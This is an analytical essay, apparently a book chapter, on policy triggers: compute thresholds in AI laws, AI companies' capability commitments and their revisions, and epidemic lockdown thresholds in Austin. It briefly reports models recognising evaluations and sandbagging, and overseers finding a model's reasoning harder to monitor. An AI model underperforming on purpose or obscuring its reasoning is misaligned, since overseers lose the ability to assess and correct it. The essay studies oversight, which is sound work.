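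Indexing would remove the wait by changing the threshold according to a formula. A law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The number of covered models would then stay fairly steady, and the rule would always apply to the models trained with the most compute. But if the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the threshold would too, and a model too dangerous to ignore one year would be exempt the next because others had grown. The lookback in Extended Benefits fails in the same way, since it treats high unemployment as normal once it has lasted two years. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone else with a single very large run.

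A formula could instead lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that it keeps tracking the same level of danger. A threshold that started at 10^26 and halved every eight months would fall to about 5.5 × 10^23 after five years. If computing prices also kept falling at the rate that Heim and Koessler report, a training run of that size would cost about $75,000. The law would then apply to students and hobbyists, and no regulator could read all their reports. If such dangerous abilities do become that cheap, supervising developers is unlikely to be enough in any case.

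The 2023 order avoided part of this problem by setting a lower threshold only for biology, where a small model might do unusual harm. This approach works when lawmakers know which field to worry about.

Lawmakers can also add a second test. If a model must both exceed the compute threshold and show a dangerous ability, the law produces fewer false alarms but just as many misses. If either is enough, the law can cover a small but dangerous model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most able models, and with user numbers to find those whose failures would affect the most people. Neither measure can replace compute as an early filter, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release.

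Rules aimed at companies avoid some of the measurement problems. Revenue and spending are already audited and do not depend on how a model was made, so a rule based on them could cover a distilled model or one that reasons for a long time. It could also apply to everything a company does, including its private use of unreleased models. Such a rule would miss a small group with a dangerous model, and a revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory with little or no revenue. According to FPF, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would have missed such a laboratory.

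The July FRONTIER text extends only the lightest duties to companies without substantial revenue. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned nothing would have to report on its models, but it would not count as "large" because that tier requires both the spending and the revenue. The higher spending thresholds therefore exempt some companies with substantial revenue, but never bring a company without it into the "large" tier.

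The company-size tests in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They determine how much a covered developer must do, but don't extend coverage to dangerous models trained with less compute. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would fall outside these rules if it had never trained a model above that threshold. To cover such a company, legislators would have to make size an alternative to compute.

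Among these laws, the EU Act comes closest to correcting errors in both directions, because the Commission can lower the threshold, raise it or designate a single model. The American laws don't provide for designation. Under the EU Act, however, the developer of a model below 10^25 floating-point operations does not have to notify the Commission, so officials have to learn about a dangerous small model from someone else, and that may not happen until many people are already using it.

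## If-then commitments tied to what AI models can do

A compute threshold identifies models that should be examined more closely. An if-then commitment specifies in advance what the developer must do if that examination finds a dangerous ability. Its indicator is the model's performance in tests, which is more open to dispute than a count of operations.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment primer. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for abilities that warrant such a commitment. They should be ones that might appear fairly soon and that carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. They should also require safeguards that are hard to build,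 since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. Helping criminals commit fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first incidents.

Karnofsky lists six candidate capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programs. Two concern cyberattacks. The remaining two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating research on AI itself.

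### A model that could replace an expert adviser

The primer works through the case of an amateur who wants a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make one, and even fewer want to. A model as helpful as a human expert would provide the missing knowledge to anyone able to use the model. Karnofsky sets the threshold at the point where a model's advice would give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests counting a chance above 10 percent as substantial, for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

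A developer whose model has this ability must have two safeguards. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop even a determined person from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The first safeguard would do little without the second, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot provide both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, before the model had the ability.

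The tests are harder to specify than the safeguards. The ideal experiment would compare novices trying to make a weapon with the model's help to novices trying without it. Nobody can run it, so researchers use substitutes. They can give novices similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the weapon. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, see which steps need the most help, and turn the conversations into automatic tests. Most often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

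Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. A model that does badly at this is therefore probably far from the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Karnofsky wants developers to pair each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show it to be harmless, and he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the threshold.

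### Why the tests need a margin

Even a careful test can understate what a model can do, because better prompts, extra tools or further training may bring out abilities that the testers missed. Activating safeguards once an ability seems near provides a buffer for these errors and for the time needed to build the safeguards.

Anthropic at first set a numerical buffer, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It tested its models each time their effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold margin. If a model fell just short of the warning level, it should still need at least a sixfold increase to reach the dangerous ability. The next test would come after a fourfold increase, leaving room for another 1.5-fold increase before the model reached that ability.

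Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise margin. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It now argues case by case that a model is far enough from a threshold. This approach better reflects what tests can establish, but outsiders can no longer check the margin against a number.

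### The three main frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks by 2024 and have since rewritten them. Under each framework, the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
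| What follows | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release, or during development at the top level | Review of the case for safety, plus security measures |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

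Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. In 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added a set of "tracked" levels in certain areas.

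Which dangers a policy covers matters as much as how its thresholds are worded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic still tests for these capabilities and restricts access to them, while under OpenAI's framework they could trigger duties. Google DeepMind has a threshold for persuasion, which was on Karnofsky's list. Anthropic has none, and OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework.

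All three companies also make allowances for rivals that don't adopt similar safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework stated that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

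Karnofsky's primer recommended "escape clauses" of this kind because careful developers would otherwise fall behind careless ones. But the least careful company can then weaken everyone's promises. If OpenAI relaxed a requirement in response to a rival's release, its next release might give a third company grounds to do the same.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic promised less in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced that policy on February 24, 2026.

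The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with the models. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is a list of projects in security, monitoring and testing. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

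Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

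Anthropic still makes a firm promise to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

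Under the usual escape clause, a promise stays in force until the company finds a reason to suspend it. Version 3 does the reverse, binding Anthropic only once it finds evidence that the promise applies. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether it does. It also says that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, though it would be free to pause without the policy.

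In return, the policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The roadmap has had some effect. In February 2026, the company set a January 2027 deadline for building an internal method of finding ways around its biological safeguards that would match the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success in October.

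In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed these policies with METR defends the change. The piece says their first goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on safeguards, and argues that a public goal can create much of the same pressure as a threat to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, also concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

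The weakness in this defense is that the old promise was meant for exactly the situation in which keeping it would hurt the company's business. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain is a close parallel. Once a company has a powerful model and rivals close behind, releasing it may look like the best choice, and everybody can foresee that. Version 3 is evidence for Karnofsky's warning, in his 2024 primer, that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He called for regulation in the long run.

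### Biology: safeguards before certainty

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft, the first time a major AI threshold had triggered action. Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.

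This is how a buffer should work. Anthropic risked a false alarm, which meant doing some extra security work and accepting that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, would block some harmless conversations by mistake.

On May 14, eight days before the requirement applied, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards rather than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be correct, but the timing shows how easily a company can change what it promised to do when the condition for doing it is about to be met.

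The safeguards also failed for a time without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers in August 2026 and raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher than "low". An if-then commitment needs checks that the safeguards are working as well as tests of the model.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds in this area. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon of a known type. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. The company came to the same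 conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher one.

Once a model crosses the lower threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The company does this by selling one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Crossing the lower threshold did not delay these releases because the safeguards were already in place.

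Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If a later model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on early detection. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, with safeguards that hold even against well-resourced attackers.

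### Cybersecurity: a pause of about four weeks

OpenAI's response to its Astra model is the clearest case of a capability threshold stopping a release. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused the model for about a month, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

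On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in tests led by experts, Astra found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and released the model with stronger safeguards.

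Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the version of its framework. The original barred further development of any model still rated Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version lets development continue if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new text "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In April 2025, therefore, the company was still deciding what the top threshold required, about 16 months before it first suspected that a model had reached it.

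The pause shows that a threshold can interrupt a valuable product, at least briefly, but not that four weeks were enough. InfoQ also reported that overseers had become substantially less able to detect misbehavior by reading Astra's written reasoning. This weakened one way of supervising the model at a time when its rating meant it needed more supervision.

OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. On December 1, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real network might be harder to break into.

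The institute believes its results support the Critical rating. It tested the models with their safeguards turned off, so the results apply only to the "if" half of the commitment. They don't show whether customers can get the same help from the released versions, which is what OpenAI's safeguards have to prevent.

### AI research: a threshold met by forecast

Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that prospectus with earlier versions.

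A developer can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic used the second, which also requires that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a model's effective compute normally grows 9 times in a year, through three times as much hardware and algorithms that are three times as efficient, it would grow 81 times (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

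The policy compares this speed with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. In August the company reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR reviewed an unredacted copy and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's policy has no written rounding rule for a ratio that just misses its threshold, as Extended Benefits does, and the uncertainty in the company's estimate is surely much larger than the 0.03 gap.

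METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not. Anthropic based its November decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold.

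The policy didn't require a halt, and none followed. It calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems check for suspicious behavior, systematic tests of the models' goals, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had begun the security projects by April and completed the bug-bounty goal in October, so some of the work preceded the trigger. By November 12, Anthropic had told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

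The determination could also make the two promises to delay relevant, since both depend on a highly capable model. Anthropic would then have to judge how close its competitors are, and they don't publish everything they know about their own models either.

### Vague thresholds and tests that run out

Karnofsky himself criticized the companies' early thresholds as too open to interpretation. OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" to people making weapons, and Google's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. Such wording did little harm while models failed easy tests, because they were below the threshold on almost any reading, but it matters once models start to pass.

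Greater precision has brought other problems. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026 and revised it again on July 8, a week before the date covered by its August report. The July revision specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if only AI kept it from slowing further. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change had a sensible reason, but it is hard to hold a company to account when it keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it.

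Tests also stop measuring improvement once models reach the top scores. According to ai.rud.is, this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of research tasks by August 2026. The remaining evidence, such as trends across several models, arrives late. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A forecast avoids the delay, but Anthropic has not published enough of its forecast for outsiders to judge it.

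### Models that recognize tests

A capable AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and could deliberately perform badly to avoid restrictions, which is called sandbagging. Infection counts do not have this problem because a virus does not react to being counted. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still learning to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was being evaluated.

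This objection undermines some results more than others. A model can hide an ability, but it cannot easily fake one it lacks, except by repeating memorized answers. Astra's attacks on the test network are therefore good evidence of what it can do. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models get better at spotting tests. Companies rely on such findings to release models without further safeguards.

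### The promisor as judge

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create the same risks anyway. These checks are useful, but the people who decide still answer to a company that earns money by releasing models.

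Outside review has revealed disagreements but has not settled them. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Under the policy, a reviewer's disagreement does not stop a release. Anthropic must obtain a review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

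The company can also limit what reviewers tell the public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the awkward one about the threshold. This gives readers more than a company's self-assessment would, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

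In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to follow the spirit of their policies more than the letter. He thinks a company would change a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would treat a model as having crossed it if the model stayed under but was obviously dangerous. He would rather see companies honor the threshold in both cases. His prediction is fairly charitable about their motives, but it implies that their decisions would depend mostly on their own judgment and little on the written thresholds.

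### The lines people would have drawn in 2020

The "retroactive if-then" argument applies if-then commitments to the past. If careful people in 2020 had listed the abilities that should make developers stop, they might well have included helping a science student make a known biological weapon, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software without guidance, and speeding up AI research. Developers have now reported all three, or expect them soon. They added safeguards, and OpenAI paused one model for about four weeks, but the leading companies kept building stronger models.

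People who make this argument think developers should do what they would have promised in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. They think each new threshold seems reasonable only because everyone has got used to passing the last one.

One reply is that people in 2020 knew less and would have drawn some lines in the wrong place. This happened with Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for more tests instead. Karnofsky's scheme also requires a halt only when the safeguards are not ready, so a developer does not break the commitment if its model crosses a threshold with adequate protection in place.

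The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether the safeguards are adequate, and an eleven-month gap in one of them gives reason for doubt. A company that relaxes a threshold while its models are still far below it is probably responding to something it has learned. If the models are already close to the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed it because of new knowledge or because the change was convenient.

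### Laws that require a framework

Some laws now require developers to publish and keep such commitments. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all build on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI.

SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, and to follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Part of following the code is having a safety framework with defined levels of risk.

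California's law lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. The more a developer promises, the harder it is to comply and the greater the legal risk, which may encourage cautious drafting. The law still makes it harder to break a promise quietly, because the developer has to change the text first and explain why.

Anthropic handles its legal duties in a compliance framework separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change to the policy need not change the document that California enforces. The November determination appeared in the prospectus, where US securities law can make a company liable for misleading investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice of it on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

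## How to choose an indicator and set the threshold

California lets AI developers choose their own thresholds, and public bodies that set thresholds seldom explain them. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, observed that few Covid-19 alert systems came with detailed reasons for their thresholds, and suspected that many rested on expert opinion alone. Yet much of the choice can be calculated once somebody has judged how bad each kind of error would be and how fast the danger grows.

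### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability that a crisis is coming, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it wastes F if no crisis comes. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a government should act once the probability of a crisis passes 10 percent, but if the two errors are equally harmful, it should wait until the probability passes 50 percent.

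M is the harm that the measure would have prevented, minus the cost of the measure. Suppose a crisis does ten times as much damage as the measure costs. If the measure prevents all of the damage, M is nine times F and the threshold is 10 percent. If it prevents only 40 percent, M is three times F and the threshold rises to 25 percent. A less effective measure therefore needs stronger evidence, even when the crisis would be just as bad.

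The same danger can justify different thresholds for different measures. Advising people to wear masks imposes little burden, so a health office can do it when the probability of an outbreak is low, while closing schools requires a higher probability. If failing to act on a real danger would be catastrophic and the measure imposes little burden, the threshold falls almost to zero, and lawmakers may as well make the measure permanent.

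A government that closes schools only when the risk reaches 10 percent is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one has said so. This implicitly weighs lost lessons against lost lives, a comparison many people dislike making.

### How often a signal is right

The probability that a signal is correct depends on how common crises are, as well as on how good the indicator is. Suppose a crisis strikes in 5 percent of years, and an indicator gives a signal in 90 percent of those years and in 10 percent of the others. Over 1,000 years, it would signal 45 of the 50 crises and give 95 false alarms in the other 950 years. Only 45 of the 140 signals, or 32 percent, would be correct.

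Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014) that banking crises tend to occur once every 20 to 25 years, so a 5 percent chance of a crisis in any given year is realistic for banking.

It can make sense to act on a signal that is usually wrong. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the government should act when the signal has more than a 10 percent chance of being right, and this one is right 32 percent of the time. But if crises came in only 1 percent of years, the same indicator would be right just 8 percent of the time, and the government should ignore it. For very rare disasters, the government needs either a more accurate indicator or a measure that does less harm when the alarm is false.

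The same figures help to decide how far to lower a threshold. If a crisis occurs in 5 percent of years and M is nine times F, detecting one more percentage point of crises justifies at most about half a point of extra false alarms (0.05 × 9 ÷ 0.95 = 0.47). Lowering the threshold is therefore an improvement if it raises detection from 70 to 90 percent and false alarms from 5 to 10 percent. Lowering it further, to reach 95 percent detection with 25 percent false alarms, would do more harm than good.

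### Leaving time for the measure to work

If a measure takes time to work, it has to start before the danger point. For something that doubles every d days and a measure that needs L days to take effect,

threshold = capacity × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a region has 1,000 hospital beds for an epidemic, the number of patients doubles every 4 days, and a lockdown needs 12 days to stop the growth. The number will double three times in those 12 days, so the lockdown has to begin at 125 patients. At that point seven of every eight beds will still be empty, so many people will think the lockdown is absurd.

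L has to cover the time hospitals take to report their figures, officials take to issue the order, and the restrictions take to show results.

The threshold depends heavily on the doubling time. In the example above, a doubling time of 7 days gives a threshold of 305 patients, and one of 2.4 days gives 31. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, which models the epidemic in central Texas, compared doubling times of 4 and 7 days and cited estimates of 2.4 to 3 days for American cities. Nobody knows the doubling time precisely early in an outbreak, so a cautious planner would assume a short one.

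If a danger grows by steady amounts, the planner instead subtracts the growth expected during the delay. If unemployment rises by 0.3 points a month and payments take two months to arrive, a program that should be paying when the rate reaches 6.5 percent has to trigger at 5.9 percent.

### Hospital triggers in Austin, Texas

In 2020 the mayor of Austin and the county judge asked researchers when the area of 2.2 million people should lock down again. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, proposed a trigger based on the seven-day average of new hospital admissions. Case counts rise and fall with the amount of testing, and deaths come weeks after infection. The number of patients in hospital is a better indicator than either, but it also depends on how long they stay.

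The researchers simulated 300 epidemics running to September 2021. In each one, the city switched between a relaxed state, with transmission 40 percent below normal, and a lockdown, with transmission 90 percent below normal. They then searched for the thresholds that required the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the risk of running out of hospital beds at or below 1 percent.

The best thresholds were 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, presumably because more people would be immune by then. This plan required about 135 days of lockdown. A threshold of 50, which a careful official might have picked by instinct, also protected the hospitals but added more than 150 days of lockdown.

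These results depended heavily on the assumption that people at high risk could reduce their exposure by 95 percent. With an 80 percent reduction, the best thresholds dropped to 30 and 110, the lockdowns lasted almost a year in total, and expected deaths rose from about 2,900 to 6,500.

The goal mattered even more than the assumptions. Duque and colleagues designed their plan to protect hospitals with the fewest lockdown days, and they said plainly that it was not designed to minimize deaths. The 2,900 expected deaths resulted from that goal, whereas the model predicted 81 deaths under a lockdown lasting the whole period.

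Austin introduced a version with several stages in May 2020. Yang and colleagues later refined it to four stages, from advice about masks (blue) to a stay-at-home order (red). They assumed that each day in a stage costs society ten times as much as a day in the stage below. They also required a 95 percent chance that intensive care units, which would fill before ordinary wards, would have enough beds. The resulting thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. They tested these thresholds and four other rules on 300 new simulations.

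| Rule | Strictest stage begins above | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, protecting intensive care | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, protecting intensive care | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, protecting hospital beds overall | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive care beds filled | 39 | 38% |
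| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 daily cases per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The intermediate stages shortened lockdown by about seven weeks compared with the two-stage rule, because milder restrictions slowed the epidemic before it reached the top threshold.

The French thresholds led to a longer lockdown than the best rule did, and a far higher risk. When 60 percent of the beds are full, the rest fill in only about three-quarters of the time it takes patient numbers to double. The lockdown therefore comes too late to prevent the surge and has to last until it passes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers optimized their own thresholds for Austin and then judged every rule with the same model.

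In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of the intensive care beds available for Covid-19 patients from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The researchers recalculated the thresholds for the two strictest stages and lowered them. City leaders feared that announcing the change immediately would damage public trust, so they waited until admissions began to climb.

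Austin entered the red stage on December 23 and left it on February 9. The number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on January 12. With the old thresholds, the city would probably have acted later and run out of beds, so continuing to check the capacity estimate mattered as much as the original optimization.

By March 22, 2021, Austin's county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 statewide and 120 in Houston's county. The Austin area also spent less time under state-ordered limits on businesses and surgery that winter than any other part of Texas. These comparisons are encouraging but cannot isolate the effect of the trigger, because the cities also differ in age, wealth and living conditions. The people who designed the system also assessed it.

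### Keeping a trigger steady

A measure is less likely to switch on and off repeatedly if its "off" level is lower than its "on" level. If a city averages 20 admissions a day, chance typically moves the seven-day average up or down by about 1.7, which is √(20/7). An "off" level four or five admissions below the "on" level would therefore prevent most switches caused by chance. The measure would run somewhat longer than necessary, but would be less likely to end too soon.

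Lawmakers can also make the "off" condition stricter by adding a second indicator. Under the 2020 plan for Austin, a lockdown would end only when daily hospital admissions were below the threshold and patients filled less than 60 percent of the available beds.

A minimum duration serves the same purpose but prevents any response to changes in the meantime. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows elevenfold in two weeks, so a minimum is much safer when it delays only the lifting of restrictions. The Austin model held each stage for at least two weeks before any change.

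Averaging reduces chance variation but delays the signal. An average over n days divides the random variation by the square root of n and, if the indicator is rising steadily, lags it by about (n − 1) ÷ 2 days. With 20 admissions a day, a single day's count typically varies by 4.5. A seven-day average reduces that to 1.7 with a delay of three days, and a 28-day average reduces it to 0.8 with a delay of almost two weeks.

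In a fast epidemic, even a seven-day average lags well behind the daily count. If the count doubles every 4 days, the average is only 63 percent of the latest daily figure. In the example with 1,000 beds, a trigger based on the average would have to be set at 79 patients instead of 125.

### Combining indicators with "and" or "or"

Suppose several indicators, like the one described earlier, each catch 90 percent of crises and give a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet years. If their errors are independent and a crisis comes in 5 percent of years, the results are as follows.

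| The trigger acts on | Crises caught | False alarms in quiet years | Signals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Both of two ("and") | 81% | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two ("or") | 99% | 19% | 22% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3% | 65% |

Joining two indicators with "and" removes most false alarms but almost doubles the misses. With these numbers, "and" does less total harm than "or" only if a miss is less than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single indicator, but none of the laws described so far uses such a rule.

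In practice, indicators are rarely independent. Infections drive both case counts and hospital admissions, so when one is wrong, the other often is too, and a second indicator adds less than the table suggests. A second indicator is more useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first.

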